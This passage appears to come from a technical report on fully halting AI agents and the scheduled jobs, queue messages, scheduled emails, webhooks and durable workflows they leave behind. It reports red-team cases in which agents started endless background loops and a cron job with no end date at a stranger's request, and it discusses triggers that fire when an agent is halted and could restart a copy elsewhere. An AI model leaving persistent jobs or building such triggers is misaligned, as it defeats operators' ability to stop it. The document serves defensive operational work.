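A user can pause or delete each cloud task, and the owner of a company account can turn off scheduled tasks for every member. Archiving the session of a past run neither pauses nor deletes the task, but it changes the label on a successful run to "Cancelled", so an operator who reads the history later could wrongly conclude that the run had no effects.

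### Recurring jobs left behind in *Agents of Chaos*

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) report in *Agents of Chaos* that twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make OpenClaw agents fail. The agents ran on rented virtual machines with email, chat and unrestricted shell access. Some used Claude Opus 4.6 and others Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

One case study tested whether a person who did not own an agent could draw it into endless work. The researcher first asked an agent named Ash to keep checking for changed files until nothing had changed. Ash waited about three minutes, found the files stable and stopped. The researcher then asked Ash to write a timestamp to a file at each check and to monitor that file for staleness. Ash started two background scripts that ran in infinite loops, one to update the file and one to watch it, and announced that the setup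 was complete. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash listed the difficulty of killing the processes later among the problems, but it left the two scripts running and offered to build a larger version.

In another attempt, the researcher told Ash and a second agent, Flux, to answer each other's messages. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the units of text for which model providers charge. The cost was small, at under 7,000 tokens a day. Flux also created a cron job, with no end date, to check for new messages from Ash. This matters more to an operator than the cost, because a request made in a chat had produced a permanent job on the owner's server, and stopping the conversation would not have removed it.

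In the same study, Shapira and colleagues found that their agents very rarely used heartbeats or cron jobs to work independently, and usually asked people for instructions instead. Software faults also frequently stopped scheduled tasks from running. An upgrade on 10 February 2026 fixed some of these faults, but the researchers still saw no such independent work unless somebody had asked for it. The study was designed to find failures, and the researcher had written the requests in this case to cause loops, so it shows that agents can leave recurring jobs behind but not how often they do.

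Unreliable schedulers make a stop harder to confirm. If a job has not run for several days, the operator may assume it has stopped for good, although a software update or restart could make it run again. The list of stored jobs is better evidence of a stop than several days without a run.

### Limits on unattended runs

A scheduler can limit the damage from a forgotten job by restricting how often it runs and how long it lasts. The job can run at most the permitted rate multiplied by its permitted lifetime. An hourly job that goes unnoticed for 30 days runs 720 times. Automatic expiry after seven days would reduce that to about 168.

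Claude Code's recurring session tasks run one last time seven days after their creation and then delete themselves, which Anthropic says limits how long a forgotten loop can run. They can run as often as once a minute, though, so one task could in principle run about 10,000 times before it expires. Cloud tasks have no general expiry, but each timetable is limited to one scheduled run an hour. The desktop app's form has the same hourly limit, but a user can get around it by asking Claude to set the schedule. OpenAI says ChatGPT limits the number of active tasks, from 3 on the free plan to 15 on the most expensive plans.

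Limits can also apply within each run. *Springdrift*, by Brady (2026), describes a system for agents that operate for weeks at a time. A central program passes work to specialist agents, each limited by default to between 5 and 10 turns, and delegation can go at most three levels deep. Scheduled work also goes through stricter safety checks than work a person requests at the keyboard. A language model assesses the finished answer from an unattended run, whereas in a live conversation the system applies only fixed rules and relies on the person to judge the answer.

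Limits on turns and delegation do not cap the number of runs, so an operator who wants to control total cost also needs an hourly limit on runs or tokens. Brady's evidence comes from one installation with one operator over 23 days and does not show how much harm the limits prevent. Even a strict limit allows a first run, which may be enough to send an unwanted payment.

### Triggers set off by silence

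Lu raises the case of a task that starts because the agent's regular signal has stopped. For example, the agent might write the time to a file every minute, and the task might start once the latest entry is more than five minutes old. If an operator halts the agent at 09:00, the task starts shortly after 09:05. The task might be harmless, such as an alert to an engineer, or it might start a copy of the agent on another machine.

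Ash's two scripts had most of the parts of such a trigger. One kept updating a timestamp in a file, and the other checked whether the timestamp had gone stale. Killing only the first script would have let the timestamp go stale, and the second would have detected it. Shapira and colleagues describe no task attached to the second script, but adding one would take a single line of code.

Most silence triggers are ordinary reliability features. Springdrift runs its components under supervisors, which restart any component that crashes. Most of its specialist agents have the restart rule "permanent", which in Erlang, the software Springdrift runs on, means that the supervisor restarts the process however it ends. systemd can do the same for a service, but it doesn't restart the service after an operator uses systemd's stop command. The operator should therefore stop the process through the supervisor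 instead of killing it directly.

Before the halt, the operator has to disable any other trigger that fires when the agent goes silent. If the operator can't access the machine the trigger is on, another program can keep sending the agent's regular signal until somebody with access removes the trigger. This works only if the operator knows about the trigger and can reproduce the signal.

### The nightly job due at 02:00

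In the invoicing example, the cron job (item (b)) runs daily at 02:00, so the operator has 17 hours after the halt to remove the cron entry or disable the account it runs under.

Removing the entry stops future runs of that job without affecting the account's other jobs. The operator lists the crontab, saves a copy as evidence, and deletes the line. They edit the file rather than run `crontab -r`, which deletes the account's entire crontab without keeping a copy. They check that last night's run has finished, because deleting the line does not end a run in progress. This method fails if the agent made a second entry elsewhere, or if a startup script or configuration tool writes the line back.

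Disabling the account can stop several jobs at once, including ones the operator has not found, depending on the method. On many Linux systems, locking the account's password prevents people from logging in with it, but cron still runs the account's jobs. Expiring the account usually prevents cron from starting them. A system-wide systemd timer may still start its service, because systemd does not normally check whether the account has expired. Processes already running under the account continue in either case.

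Expiring the account also stops any legitimate jobs that run under it, such as the company's backups or payroll. The crontab is still there, so reactivating the account also reactivates the nightly job.

With 17 hours available, the operator should remove the entry and confirm that it is gone. It also makes sense to expire the account if only the agent used it, or if the operator suspects other entries and cannot search for them all before 02:00. The next morning, the operator should check that the cron log shows no run at 02:00 and read the crontab again, because the log would also show no run if the cron daemon had stopped.

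## Message queues, scheduled emails and webhooks

The operator in the invoicing example has 17 hours to deal with the nightly job, but only five minutes before the consumer empties the queue of payment reminders. The operator also has to handle the email due at 17:00 and the webhook for overdue invoices. The queue, the email and the webhook all depend on a system that holds a message for the agent and passes it on later.

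### From producer to acknowledgement

The program that puts a message in a queue is the producer, and the server that stores the message is the broker. Two common brokers are Amazon SQS, a service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), and RabbitMQ, an open-source program. In the invoicing example the agent is the producer, and each reminder takes this path:

1. The agent sends the broker a message, such as "remind customer 4417 about invoice 882". The broker stores it and confirms receipt, which completes the agent's tool call.
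2. A consumer receives a copy. The broker keeps the original but stops offering it to other consumers.
3. The consumer hands the reminder to the mail provider.
4. The consumer sends the broker an acknowledgement, which means that it has dealt with the message, and the broker deletes the original.

The agent takes part only in the first step, so halting it doesn't affect the other three. The harness's log doesn't show which reminders went out. RabbitMQ's *Consumer Acknowledgements and Publisher Confirms* explains that the confirmation to the producer is separate from the consumer's acknowledgement, so the producer learns only that the broker has accepted the message.

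Brokers differ in how long they wait for the acknowledgement. SQS hides a message for a set time after a consumer receives it, 30 seconds by default and 12 hours at most, according to AWS's *Amazon SQS visibility timeout*. If the consumer has not deleted the message by then, SQS offers it again. RabbitMQ waits as long as the consumer's channel (its session with the broker) stays open, up to a default limit of 30 minutes, according to RabbitMQ's *Consumers*.

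Kafka, another widely used broker, keeps messages in an ordered log for a set period, even after consumers acknowledge them. It also records how far each group of consumers has read. Moving that position back makes the consumers process old messages again, and moving it forward makes them skip messages.

### Why killing a worker can repeat an effect

Most queues offer at-least-once delivery, meaning that the broker keeps delivering a message until a consumer acknowledges it. The broker cannot check whether the consumer did the work. If an operator kills a consumer before it acknowledges a message, the message stays in the queue and the broker gives it to another consumer. If the killed consumer had already handed a reminder email to the mail provider, the customer receives a second reminder. If it had not yet contacted the mail provider, the next consumer sends the first reminder.

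RabbitMQ puts unacknowledged messages back in the queue when the channel closes, though it can take some time to detect that a consumer has gone. SQS hides a message when a worker receives it and makes it available again when the hiding period ends. A worker that needs longer than the default 30 seconds can extend this period, so a message may reappear up to 12 hours after the worker received it. If an operator kills such a worker at 09:02 and sees no available messages at noon, one could still appear that evening. SQS counts hidden messages separately, so the operator has to check that number too.

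Neither time limit stops the consumer's code. If a worker freezes for a minute while handling an SQS message, a second worker can pick up the same message and send the reminder. When the first worker resumes, it may send the reminder again.

The number of repeats depends on how often a worker acknowledges its messages. If a worker sends one reminder at a time and acknowledges each before starting the next, stopping it can cause at most one to be sent again. RabbitMQ also lets a consumer acknowledge many messages together, so stopping a worker that does this after every 50 reminders could cause up to 50 to be sent again.

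RabbitMQ marks redelivered messages, so the next consumer should check whether the effect has already happened. The mark doesn't prove that it has, because the first consumer may have stopped before doing anything. SQS's standard queues can occasionally deliver a message twice even when nobody has killed a worker. A request key like the one used for the payment protects against duplicate reminders in both cases if the mail provider recognises it or the consumers keep their own record of the reminders they have sent.

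In RabbitMQ's automatic acknowledgement mode, the broker treats messages as delivered as soon as it sends them. Killing the consumer therefore loses any messages it still holds, and those reminders are never sent. This mode doesn't limit how many messages a consumer can hold, so the queue may look empty while a consumer still has hundreds of reminders in memory. To stop those reminders, the operator has to stop the consumer, because the broker has already passed them on.

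### Pausing, purging, setting aside and expiry

An operator can keep a queue from producing more effects in several ways, but none of them takes back a message that a running consumer has already received.

| Action | Messages still in the queue | Messages a consumer already holds |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the consumers | They stay and can be processed later | The consumer may finish them |
| Purge the queue | The broker deletes them permanently | RabbitMQ keeps its copies; SQS deletes its copies; the consumer can act in both cases |
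| Set messages aside | They wait outside the normal flow until somebody retrieves them | No change unless the consumer itself sets them aside |
| Let messages expire | The broker discards them or moves them to another queue | The consumer can still act after the expiry time |

**Pausing** is the easiest action to reverse. In RabbitMQ, the operator can have each consumer cancel its subscription so that the broker stops sending it messages. According to RabbitMQ's documentation, a consumer may still receive messages between sending the cancel request and getting the reply. It also keeps the messages it received earlier. The documentation recommends letting each consumer hold 100 to 300 unacknowledged messages for good throughput, so a cancelled consumer could still send a few hundred reminders.

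Workers fetch their own messages from SQS, so the operator pauses them by making them stop fetching. Ideally each worker finishes its current message, acknowledges it and exits, which avoids processing the message twice. Many companies run software that adds workers when a queue grows. The operator has to turn that software off first, or it may replace the workers that have just stopped.

**Purging** deletes the contents of a queue, but RabbitMQ's purge command skips messages that are awaiting acknowledgement. The *FAQ* from CloudAMQP, a company that hosts RabbitMQ, therefore recommends first closing the consumer's channel, which returns those messages to the queue, and then purging. Some client libraries reconnect automatically and may take the messages back before the purge, so the operator should stop the consumer program before closing its channel.

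An SQS purge also deletes hidden messages but can take up to 60 seconds, according to AWS's *PurgeQueue*. Consumers may still receive messages during that minute and, at 10 a second, could send 600 more reminders. Pausing the consumers before purging makes sense here too. SQS may also delete messages that other programs send during the purge. Nobody can recover the deleted messages, so an operator who needs evidence of what the agent queued has to copy them first.

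**Setting messages aside** keeps them for later inspection. In Azure Service Bus, Microsoft's message broker, a consumer can defer a message, and a program can then retrieve it only by its sequence number. Operators can find deferred messages by browsing the queue, which doesn't remove them. According to Microsoft, a deferred message doesn't expire until a program tries to receive it, so it could stay in the queue long after the incident is over.

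Many brokers also have dead-letter queues, which collect messages that consumers have repeatedly failed to process. When a consumer rejects a message in RabbitMQ, the broker moves it to a dead-letter queue if the company has set one up, and otherwise discards it. Purging the main queue doesn't clear the dead-letter queue. An engineer who later finds 1,800 "failed" reminders there might assume that a fault caused the failures and send them all back for processing.

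**Expiry** limits how long a forgotten message can stay available. The creator of a RabbitMQ queue can set a lifetime for its messages, and an hour might be enough for a reminder due this morning. SQS keeps messages for at most 14 days. Barking Iguana's *How to Stop SQS Duplicate Processing with Visibility Timeout*, a post on a personal blog, notes that a message keeps its original timestamp when it moves to a dead-letter queue, so one that spent three days in the main queue has at most 11 days left.

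A consumer that checks a message's expiry time before acting can also discard expired messages it already holds. An operator raises the epoch number when stopping the agent, so the same check could refuse messages with a lower number.

### How many reminders go out before the consumers stop

The number of late effects from a queue depends on the backlog, the speed of the consumers and the time it takes to stop them. Let B be the number of messages waiting at the halt, r the number that all the consumers together handle per second, and t the number of seconds until they stop. They handle r × t messages in that time unless the queue runs out first. If nothing else adds messages, the number that take effect is therefore approximately

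**min(B, r × t).**

In the invoicing example in item (c), the backlog is 3,000 reminders and the consumer sends 10 a second. If the operator pauses the consumer at 09:02, t is 120 seconds, so the consumer has sent 10 × 120 = 1,200 reminders and 1,800 remain in the queue. Without the pause, it would have sent all 3,000 by 09:05.

This calculation assumes that the consumer stops completely at 09:02. Suppose instead that it uses RabbitMQ, holds 200 reminders in memory, and keeps processing them after the operator cancels its subscription. It then runs for another 20 seconds and sends 1,400 reminders in total, leaving 1,600. If the operator instead kills the program at 09:02, the 200 return to the queue, including any that the consumer has sent but not acknowledged.

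Other programs may also add reminders, at a rate of *a* per second. The number of late effects is then about min(B + *a* × t, r × t), and some of those reminders are unrelated to the agent. The operator can tell the agent's reminders from the others only if each message includes an identifier for the producer or run that created it.

A company can reduce the count by preparing in advance. If the operator's stop button also pauses the consumer within 10 seconds, only 100 reminders go out. Limiting the consumer to one reminder a second would keep the number to 120 even with the two-minute delay, but an ordinary batch of 3,000 would then take 50 minutes instead of five. The slower rate seems well worth it for reminders that are not urgent.

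The 1,800 remaining reminders will stay unsent only while the consumer is off. A restart or a routine software update could turn the consumer back on, and it would immediately resume sending. The operator should block restarts until somebody has decided which reminders to keep.

### Who holds a scheduled message

To withdraw a scheduled email or chat message, the operator first needs to know where it is waiting. The agent may have given it to a mail provider, left it in a person's mailbox, or set a timer to write and send it later. In the last case no message exists yet, so the operator has to cancel the timer.

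SendGrid, an email service owned by Twilio, holds scheduled emails on its own servers. To cancel one, the operator needs an API key (a password for programs) and the email's batch ID. Twilio's *Canceling a scheduled send* explains that the sender creates this ID first and attaches it when scheduling the email. The harness should save the ID, because SendGrid doesn't return it when it accepts the email.

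SendGrid accepts cancellations until 10 minutes before an email's scheduled time. According to Twilio's *Cancel scheduled sends*, a cancelled email stays in the sending queue until the scheduled time, when SendGrid discards it, so finding it in the queue before then doesn't mean the cancellation failed. The operator can also pause an email. SendGrid then keeps it for up to 72 hours after the scheduled time and sends it if somebody resumes the batch.

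Twilio also limits how many batches a customer can pause or cancel at one time, though one of its two pages gives the limit as 10 and the other as 100. An agent that gave every email its own batch could leave an operator with more batches than either limit allows. If the agent put all the emails from one run in a single batch, the operator could cancel them together.

Slack's `chat.deleteScheduledMessage` method can delete a scheduled message until 60 seconds before it is due. The caller needs a valid token, the channel and the message's ID, and can recover a lost ID by listing the messages it has scheduled. Programs can schedule messages up to 120 days ahead, so a search limited to the next few days could miss some. Slack returns the same error for a wrong ID and for a message it has already posted, so the operator has to look in the channel to tell which has happened.

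Nylas, which connects software to users' email accounts, has an even shorter cut-off. According to its *Cancel a scheduled message*, a program can cancel up to 10 seconds before the sending time. Nylas accepts later cancellation requests but cannot guarantee they will work.

Roam's *Cancel a scheduled message*, which covers chat messages in Roam's workplace software, warns that a cancellation sent once the message is due may return success even though the message still goes out. Only the bot account that scheduled a message can cancel it. Any other account gets a "not found" error even when the message exists, so an administrator using their own bot could wrongly conclude that there is nothing to cancel.

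These rules make the agent's credentials useful for cleaning up. If the operator revokes the only token that can cancel a message, the message may still go out, because the provider already holds it. The operator should cancel the message before revoking the token, or make sure another account has permission to cancel it.

Brokers can also hold scheduled messages. When a program schedules a message, Azure Service Bus returns a sequence number that the program can use to cancel it. Microsoft notes that the number is valid only until the scheduled time. The message then joins the ordinary queue under a new number, and the operator has to stop it there.

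Microsoft's email services have less clear limits. Microsoft Graph, the interface programs use to access Microsoft 365, has no ordinary setting for delaying an email. PnP's *Send a delayed message*, a sample from a Microsoft 365 developer community, works around this by attaching a hidden Outlook property with the sending time. The sample has no step for cancelling the email. Graph returns only a success code when it accepts an email, so the agent doesn't receive an ID to save.

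The operator would have to look for such an email in the mailbox. When a person schedules an email in Outlook, the new version keeps it in the Drafts folder and the classic version keeps it in the Outbox, according to Microsoft. Slipstick, a website about Outlook, explains that in classic Outlook's online mode, Microsoft's mail server holds the email and can send it while Outlook is closed. In the default cached mode, Outlook holds the email on the user's computer. Switching that computer off delays the email, but Outlook may send it when somebody next opens the program.

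### The email due at 17:00

In the invoicing example, the mail provider holds an email until 17:00 (item (d)). The last moment to withdraw it depends on the provider's rules:

- Under SendGrid's rules, the operator has until 16:50, which is seven hours and 50 minutes after the halt.
- Under Nylas's rules, the operator has until 16:59:50.
- If the item were a Slack message, the operator would have until just before 16:59.

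The operator shouldn't wait for these cut-offs, because finding the ID may take longer than expected. With SendGrid, the operator looks up the batch ID in the harness's log and checks which other emails share it, since cancelling the batch cancels all of them. If the operator isn't sure whether the customer should receive the email, they can pause it and have until 17:00 three days later to decide.

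If the agent never attached a batch ID, the operator cannot use this method and should contact SendGrid well before 16:50. Revoking the agent's API key may not stop the email, because SendGrid accepted it while the key was still valid. After 17:00, the operator checks SendGrid's delivery log to confirm that the email wasn't sent. If it was, the company can only send a correction.

### Webhook subscriptions and endpoints

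A webhook depends on a subscription and an endpoint, which usually belong to different systems. The subscription is a record at the sender, such as an online invoicing service, that lists the events to report and the web address to call. The endpoint is the program that answers at that address. An agent with access to the invoicing service can create a subscription in one tool call, and the service then calls the endpoint without the agent.

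Deleting a webhook subscription stops the sender from creating calls for new events, but it doesn't stop an endpoint that is already processing an earlier call. Senders differ in how they handle calls waiting to be retried, and some may still deliver them.

Deleting the endpoint prevents calls from taking effect but leaves the subscription in place, so the sender keeps calling the address and receiving errors. If a developer later puts a new program at the same address, perhaps when restoring the company's website from a backup, the calls will work again.

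Senders generally treat a webhook call as delivered if the endpoint returns a success code within a time limit. If it doesn't, many senders retry at increasing intervals. Stripe, a payment company, retries for up to three days, while GitHub doesn't retry automatically but lets users resend a failed call by hand. KubeMQ's *Reliability* describes further steps in that vendor's messaging software. After retries fail, a circuit breaker suspends calls to the failing address, and a dead-letter queue stores the undelivered messages.

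Retries can repeat an effect, just as redelivery from a queue can. If an endpoint charges a customer and then crashes before responding, the sender treats the call as failed and tries again. An operator who kills the endpoint mid-request can therefore cause a second charge, unless the endpoint uses the event's ID to detect the duplicate.

A disabled endpoint can also receive a backlog when it is turned back on, because the sender keeps retrying calls that failed while it was off. If e events happen per day, the endpoint is off for d days and the sender retries each call for w days, up to about e × min(d, w) calls may still be waiting. They may arrive over several hours, because each call follows its own retry schedule.

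The operator can avoid the backlog by replacing the endpoint with a small program that records each call, answers with a success code and does nothing else. The sender then treats the calls as delivered and doesn't retry them. The company has to process any legitimate events from that record later, because the sender may not send them again.

### The webhook for overdue invoices

In the invoicing example, the invoicing service calls a cloud function whenever an invoice becomes overdue (item (e)), so the operator has no fixed deadline for stopping it.

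Suppose 20 invoices fall overdue each day and the service retries failed calls for three days. If the operator disables only the function at 09:00 on Monday, about 60 calls will be waiting by 09:00 on Thursday. If a colleague then switches the function back on for another purpose, it could act on all 60, three days after the agent stopped.

If the function can do serious harm, the operator should disable it first, since that takes effect at the company's own end. The operator then deletes the subscription at the invoicing service so that the service stops adding new calls to the backlog. If other programs use the function, deleting only the subscription avoids interrupting them, but calls already awaiting a retry may still get through.

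Next, the operator checks the function's log for runs that began before it was turned off. A run that started at 08:59:59 may continue until it finishes or reaches the cloud provider's time limit. The operator also checks the service's list of failed and pending calls, although a call in transit between the two systems may not appear in either system's records.

If the service cannot cancel pending calls, the operator keeps the function off for three days after deleting the subscription, until the last retry has passed. Before switching it back on, the operator lists the subscriptions again, because the agent may have created a second one that points to the same function.

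## Workflow engines that resume on their own

Unlike a queue, which holds separate messages, a durable workflow engine stores the state of a whole process and resumes it after a crash. The process can therefore also resume after an operator tries to stop it by switching off machines.

### How Temporal stores and replays a process

Temporal is an open-source workflow engine that companies can run themselves or rent as a cloud service. Its server, the Temporal Service, stores the state of every process, and programs called workers run the code, usually on the company's own machines. A workflow is the code that sets the order of the steps. An activity is the code for one step, typically one that affects another system, such as charging a card.

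In the invoicing example, a workflow waits three days and then charges a late fee (item (f)). If it runs on Temporal and the wait began on a Monday, the process goes as follows:

1. At 08:00 on Monday, a worker runs the workflow code until it reaches the wait. The service stores a timer due at 08:00 on Thursday, and the worker can drop the workflow from memory.
2. On Thursday, the service notes that the timer has fired and puts a task in a queue that the workers check.
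3. A worker takes the task. If it no longer has the workflow in memory, it fetches the event history, which is the service's record of every step so far, and runs the code again from the first line. This is called replay. Where the history contains a step's result, the worker uses that result instead of repeating the step, so the code soon reaches the line after the wait.
4. The code requests the activity that charges the fee. A worker carries it out, and the service adds the result to the history.

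Replay works only if the code makes the same choices each time. Any result that could differ on a second run, such as a language model's reply, must therefore come from the history.

The agent itself may run on the workflow engine. Temporal's *Replay '26 Launch Recap* (2026) announced integrations with OpenAI's and Google's software kits for building agents. If the agent's loop is a workflow, killing the process that runs it doesn't halt the agent, because another worker recovers the model's earlier replies from the workflow's history and queries the model for the next action. The operator has to stop the workflow itself.

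### Why switching off workers only delays the work

A workflow doesn't need a worker while it waits. If an operator switches off every worker during the three-day wait, the timer keeps running in the service, and the next task stays in the queue until a worker connects, possibly from a machine the operator has overlooked.

If a worker dies while running an activity, Temporal normally starts the activity again. According to Temporal's *Activity Execution*, the service doesn't detect the loss directly, so it waits for the start-to-close timeout, which limits the length of a single attempt, and then follows the activity's retry policy. By default, this policy sets no limit on the number of attempts. If an activity with a one-hour timeout starts at 08:55 and the operator kills its worker at 09:00, the next attempt begins at about 09:55, when the operator may think the work ended at 09:00.

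The new attempt can repeat an effect, just as a redelivered queue message can. For example, it may repeat a charge that the first attempt made but didn't report, so a payment's request key has to stay the same across attempts.

Activities can send the service short progress messages called heartbeats. With a heartbeat timeout of 30 seconds, the service detects a dead worker in about half a minute instead of an hour. Temporal's *Long-Running Activity* explains that heartbeats can also store progress details, which let the next attempt continue from the last checkpoint. An activity written this way therefore recovers from the loss of its worker within about a minute.

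Disconnecting a worker from the service can be worse than killing it. In *Best practices for long-running activities*, a thread on Temporal's user forum, a developer worried that an activity would keep running after its heartbeats stopped getting through, while the service started a second attempt. A respondent who had read Temporal's code replied that a connection failure only produced a log entry and didn't cancel the activity, and filed an issue to have this fixed. If the fault remains, an operator who blocks only the connection to Temporal could have two copies of the same activity running at once.

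### Cancel, terminate, pause and reset

Temporal has four commands that interrupt a workflow, and only terminate is certain to end it.

| Command | Workflow code | Activity already running | Three-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel | A worker delivers the request; the code can clean up first or ignore it | Can learn of the request through its heartbeat | Normally ends early |
| Terminate | Runs no further | Can learn through its heartbeat that the workflow has closed | Ends; the next step never starts |
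| Pause | Makes no progress until somebody unpauses it | Continues | Timer keeps running |
| Reset | The current run ends and a new one starts from a chosen point in the history | Same as for terminate | Starts again if the chosen point is before the wait |

**Cancel** lets the workflow undo steps it has already taken, but Temporal's *Cancellation and termination* states that developers have to write that cleanup themselves. A worker must deliver the request, so cancelling a workflow has no effect while all the workers are off. The workflow's code can also mishandle the request. In the late-fee workflow, a badly written error handler might treat the interrupted wait as complete and charge the fee three days early.

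**Terminate** takes effect in the service immediately, without a worker. Temporal's guide for Python developers compares it to killing a process and recommends it only for a stuck workflow that can't be cancelled normally. That advice is reasonable for routine operation, but an operator who has halted an agent has more reason to terminate, because cancelling runs more of the workflow's code. If the workflow is the agent's own loop, that code could query the model again.

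**Pause** holds a workflow in place without stopping its timers, according to Temporal's *Workflow Pause*. If the operator pauses the late-fee workflow on Monday and a colleague unpauses it a week later, the timer will already have fired and the workflow will charge the fee immediately. A cancel request sent during the pause takes effect only after someone unpauses the workflow, but terminate works immediately. The company has to enable pausing in advance, and the operator has to pause workflows one at a time. Temporal has no indicator for when activities that were already running have finished.

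"Pause" means something different in Hatchet, another engine for background work. Hatchet's *Pausing Workflows* says that pausing a workflow prevents new runs from starting but lets current runs continue. Runs triggered by events during the pause stay queued until somebody unpauses the workflow or the runs expire.

**Reset** is a repair command that restarts a workflow from a chosen point and discards all progress after it. If the workflow charged a fee after that point, the new run may charge it again. Reset also works on a closed workflow for as long as the service keeps the workflow's history, so a colleague debugging the incident could restart a workflow that the operator has terminated.

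### Heartbeats as the channel for cancellation

Temporal's service doesn't initiate contact with its workers, so a running activity normally receives a cancellation only in the service's reply to its heartbeat. An activity that never sends heartbeats therefore runs to completion even after a cancellation request. According to Temporal's *Activity Operations*, a successful response to a cancel command means only that the service has accepted the request, not that the activity has stopped.

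The workflow can close before its activity ends, so an operator may see the status "Canceled" while the activity is still running. When the activity tries to report its result, the report fails and Temporal schedules no more retries, as a reply in the forum thread *How to terminate or cancel a unlimited-retry workflow elegantly* explains. The late effects are then limited to one attempt, but if that attempt sends 3,000 reminders in a loop, it can send all of them after the cancel.

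Even with heartbeats, an activity may not receive the cancellation immediately. In *Problems cancelling a running activity from parent workflow*, a user reported delays of up to 80% of the heartbeat timeout. With a 30-second timeout, that is 24 seconds, in which an activity sending 10 reminders a second could send 240 more. In Temporal's Java SDK, activities without a heartbeat timeout send heartbeats only once a minute, according to a reply in *Activity Cancellation Heartbeat*. The activity's code can also catch the cancellation error and continue, and Temporal sends each activity only one cancellation request.

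Two answers on Temporal's forum seem to disagree about whether running activities are notified when their workflow is terminated. According to *What exactly happens when we do terminate and cancel a workflow?*, the server doesn't notify workers of a termination, so running activities continue. In *Difference between Cancel and Terminate in Workflow*, however, a user tested an activity that sent a heartbeat every half second. The user expected a cancellation error only after a cancel, but the activity also received one after a termination. The reply was that terminating a workflow cancels all its activities.

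Temporal's documentation reconciles the two answers. An activity can receive a cancellation because its workflow has closed, with the error message NOT_FOUND, but only if the activity sends heartbeats. After somebody terminates the workflow, the activity's next heartbeat refers to work that is no longer open, and the worker turns the resulting error into a cancellation. The service doesn't send a notice of the termination. Temporal's *Class ActivityCancellationDetails*, from the .NET SDK reference, likewise has one property for an explicit cancel request and another for an activity that is "gone from server", for example because its workflow has completed.

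An activity that sends no heartbeats receives no notice of the termination while it is running. This is consistent with a third thread, *Activities still running after workflow is terminated*, in which a user's endless loop kept writing log entries after the user terminated its workflow.

To stop such an activity, the operator should terminate the workflow first and then kill the worker. If the operator kills the worker first, Temporal may restart the activity on another worker before the operator terminates the workflow. Killing the worker also interrupts any activities it is running for other workflows, and Temporal will retry those.

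Temporal has begun to remove the need for heartbeats in cancellation. According to Temporal (2026), activities using the June release of its Java SDK with a recent enough server can receive cancellation requests without waiting for a heartbeat reply, though their code must still check for the requests. In its general documentation, Temporal still tells developers that activities must send heartbeats, and that is the safer assumption for existing systems.

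### Child workflows, standalone activities and schedules

A workflow can start child workflows, each with its own history. A setting called the parent close policy determines what happens to a child when its parent closes. By default, the service terminates the child. With the "abandon" setting, the child continues, and with "request cancel", it receives a cancellation request that it can ignore. If an agent started its helper agents as child workflows with the "abandon" setting, terminating the agent's workflow would leave them all running. Pausing a parent doesn't pause its children, whatever the setting.

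A program can also start an activity directly, without a workflow. Terminating workflows doesn't affect these standalone activities, so the operator has to look for them separately. Temporal lets operators terminate them in batches, for example all running activities of one type. As with other activities, terminating one closes its record immediately, but the code can detect this only through a heartbeat.

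Terminating a workflow run leaves its schedule in place, and the schedule starts another run at the next set time. By default, a Temporal schedule skips a start if the previous run is still open, so terminating a stuck run allows later ones to start. With the "buffer one" setting, the service holds one start until the current run ends, so terminating that run launches the next one immediately. The operator should therefore pause or delete the schedule before terminating the run.

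Pausing the current run instead can prevent Temporal from starting another, because it still counts a paused run as active. Temporal's older cron feature works differently from schedules. Cancelling a cron workflow ends only the current run, while terminating it ends the series.

### Stopping work in AWS Step Functions and Azure Durable Functions

AWS Step Functions and Microsoft's Azure Durable Functions also save a process's state so that it can continue after a fault. They differ from Temporal in how much of the work a stop ends.

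| Engine and command | Activity or other step already running | Child processes |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal, terminate | Continues unless it learns of the termination through a heartbeat and its code stops | End by default |
| Step Functions, stop | Cloud functions continue; the engine tries to cancel jobs it was waiting for | End if the parent was waiting for them to finish; otherwise continue |
| Durable Functions, terminate | Continues to its end | Continue by default |

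In Step Functions, what continues after a stop depends on how the developer connected each step. If a step has called a function on AWS's Lambda service, that function keeps running, and Lambda functions can run for up to 15 minutes. For some other services, the developer can have Step Functions start a job and wait for it to finish. If an operator stops the process during such a job, Step Functions tries to cancel the job too, but it needs permission to do so. Revoking the process's permissions before stopping it could leave the job running. Operators can restart a stopped process from the point where it ended within 14 days of the stop.

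Step Functions, like Temporal, has workers that fetch tasks. After a stop, a worker's next heartbeat returns an error. AWS's older Simple Workflow Service similarly passes cancel requests to workers through their heartbeats.

In Azure Durable Functions, the terminate command ends only the workflow it names. Activities and child workflows that have already started run to completion, although some newer versions of Microsoft's library can also terminate the child workflows if the caller requests it. The command is a queued message that the customer's own application has to handle, so the workflow stays open while that application is off. Temporal's service, by contrast, can terminate a workflow even when every worker is off.

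### Khan's tests of Temporal

Khan ran the same kinds of probe on Temporal to test whether moving an agent to a durable engine would fix the failures he had found in agent frameworks. He used a local server and the Python SDK, and allowed each activity only one attempt so Temporal's automatic retries could not cause any of the results.

In the replay test, a workflow completed an activity and then waited for approval. Khan shut down the worker, gave the approval and started a new worker with nothing in memory, which had to replay the whole history. The activity's effect still occurred only once. Because of the one-attempt limit, the test doesn't cover a worker that crashes after acting but before reporting its result. With retries on, the effect could occur twice in that case.

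Temporal did not prevent the other late effects:

- **Cancellation:** a blocking activity without heartbeats acted after the caller had seen the cancellation. The same activity with heartbeats stopped and had no effect.
- **Timeout:** an activity that ran past its start-to-close timeout acted after the caller had received the timeout error. Temporal's own log recorded that the activity had finished late.
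- **Approval:** an activity running in parallel with an approval wait acted while the workflow's status was "awaiting_decision", so a later rejection could not prevent it.

The cancellation and timeout results match Temporal's documentation. Khan doesn't say the approval result contradicts it, because Temporal never implies that a wait in one branch pauses the others. The results were the same in two environments and follow from the engine's design, so they probably apply well beyond these small tests. Of the failures Khan tested, the engine by itself prevents only the repetition of completed steps. To prevent the others, developers have to add heartbeats or a separate check before each effect.

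### Agent frameworks that repeat a step on resume

Some agent frameworks also save a run and resume it later, but with less detailed records than Temporal's. LangGraph resumes from the start of the step that requested approval. If a step emails a customer and then asks a manager to approve a refund, LangGraph reruns the whole step after the manager approves and emails the customer again. Khan found this double execution in both the Python and JavaScript versions. LangGraph's documentation describes the behaviour, and a user had independently reported that a resumed JavaScript run restarted from the beginning.

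The other three frameworks Khan tested for this didn't repeat the effect. Microsoft's Agent Framework and OpenAI's Agents SDK save completed results with the data needed to resume, and LlamaIndex Workflows restores the progress of each step. Microsoft's framework also passed when a new process resumed the run.

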